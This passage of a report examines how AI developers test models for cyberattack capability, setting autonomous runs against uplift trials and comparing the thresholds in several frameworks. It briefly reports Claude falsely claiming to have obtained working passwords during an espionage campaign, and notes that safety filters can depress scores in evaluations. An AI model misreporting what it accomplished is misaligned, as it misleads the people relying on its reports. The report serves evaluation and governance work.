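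The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company did not publish technical indicators that other investigators could have used to check it. The meaning of 80% of an espionage campaign is also unclear, since choosing the target may take a minute and matter more than a week of scanning. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check them.

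Both the survey and the espionage case point to an arrangement in which software executes and people make a few choices, which is almost the opposite of an executor-only run. Evaluators could imitate it by letting an agent run commands freely while a person makes decisions at a few points fixed in advance. They would still need autonomous runs for comparison, to help show whether the attackers needed to make those few decisions or were only being careful.

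### What the developers' thresholds ask

Most leading developers have published frameworks that name the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds two ideas in most of the cyber thresholds: significant help for people with limited expertise, and an attack that the AI carries out from start to finish without human intervention. Evaluators need an uplift trial to test for the first and autonomous runs to test for the second.

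The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts most weight on autonomy. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on unknown weaknesses in many hardened systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

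OpenAI's other main document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines the risk more in terms of uplift, as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve. A model could meet this definition without being able to finish an attack alone.

Google DeepMind defines cyber risk as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". In the wording the Frontier Model Forum quoted in February 2026, a model reaches the critical level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The April 2026 version of DeepMind's framework added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

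The Frontier Model Forum's list of February 2026 still quoted Anthropic's concern with models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", which covers both helping human attackers and carrying out attacks autonomously. Eleven days later, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained this wording. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it published to comply with a Californian law.

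| Developer | Threshold or definition | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Automated attacks on defended targets | Autonomous runs |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Lower barriers or greater impact | Uplift trials, autonomous runs |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds severe harm | Uplift trials and an estimate of harm |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | – |
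| Amazon | Material uplift for a moderately skilled person | Uplift trials with such people |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network | Autonomous runs on such a network |

None of these thresholds requires an executor-only run. Such a run could serve as an early warning, but it doesn't count as "without human intervention" on a strict reading, and it doesn't measure uplift because it has no control group.

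A threshold stated in words has to be turned into a test. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, contains sample text that shows how this might work. The sample threshold is a model that could carry out damaging attacks autonomously for no more than human experts would cost. The corresponding test is whether the model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR offers this as an example, not a recommendation. The test measures autonomy well enough but leaves out cost, so a model could pass it while costing more than the expert. Adding a price limit to each run would fix that.

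### How the evidence enters a decision

OpenAI has based its recent decisions mainly on autonomous ability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company links the growing risk to models that can work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. Its models' score on a CTF test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI therefore began to plan as though every new model might reach the High level.

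In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, based on internal evaluations and expert judgement. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when autonomous runs set only a lower limit on ability. It allowed OpenAI to treat Astra as potentially dangerous without first proving that it was.

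Amazon's evaluation of an earlier model shows how hard it is to reach a reassuring conclusion. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) combined automated tests with work by experts and concluded that the model was safe to release. A model crosses the cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

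In the automated part, Nova Premier answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on 40 public CTF challenges. The researchers counted the share of challenges each model solved "in a single response". That would normally rule out reading an error and trying again, but their examples show Nova Premier running several commands in turn. Because the test had no human participants, it could not measure how much the model helps a moderately skilled person.

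Some of the failures in the examples also reflect refusal, while others reflect inability. In one challenge, Nova Premier had worked out the attack when a content filter stopped it from writing the final code. In others, it described a correct approach but did not finish, which the researchers think is probably due to its safety training. If so, the scores measure the product with its safeguards on, and someone who bypassed them might get a more capable model. METR, which reviewed the separate tests of AI research ability, recommended repeating some of those tests with the safeguards off.

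For the human part, Amazon's own security teams tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They found that the model or its filters blocked the more advanced requests. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many attempts they made, and there was no control group. Outside organisations reviewed the biological and AI research tests, but the paper names none for the cyber tests.

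Testing with experts is useful because if skilled people can't get anything dangerous out of a model, less skilled people probably can't either. But experts are the wrong people for measuring uplift, because a model may teach a student a great deal that an expert already knows. Amazon's evidence supports the claim that the safeguards resisted its own teams, but only indirectly supports the claim about moderately skilled attackers. A trial with students, half of them without the model, would have tested the claim about moderately skilled attackers much better.

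Critics also question whether such evaluations can support decisions at all. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, who called the tests "useless". Slater is a founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The tests can still show that a weaker model has fallen behind, but once several models score close to 100%, an autonomous score no longer shows which is most dangerous.

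The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Better evaluation designs would only partly address this. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift, or on how to treat a small gain for a very large number of novices. If a well-run trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 15%, one developer could hold the model back because the rate had tripled, while another could release it because the rate had risen by only ten percentage points.
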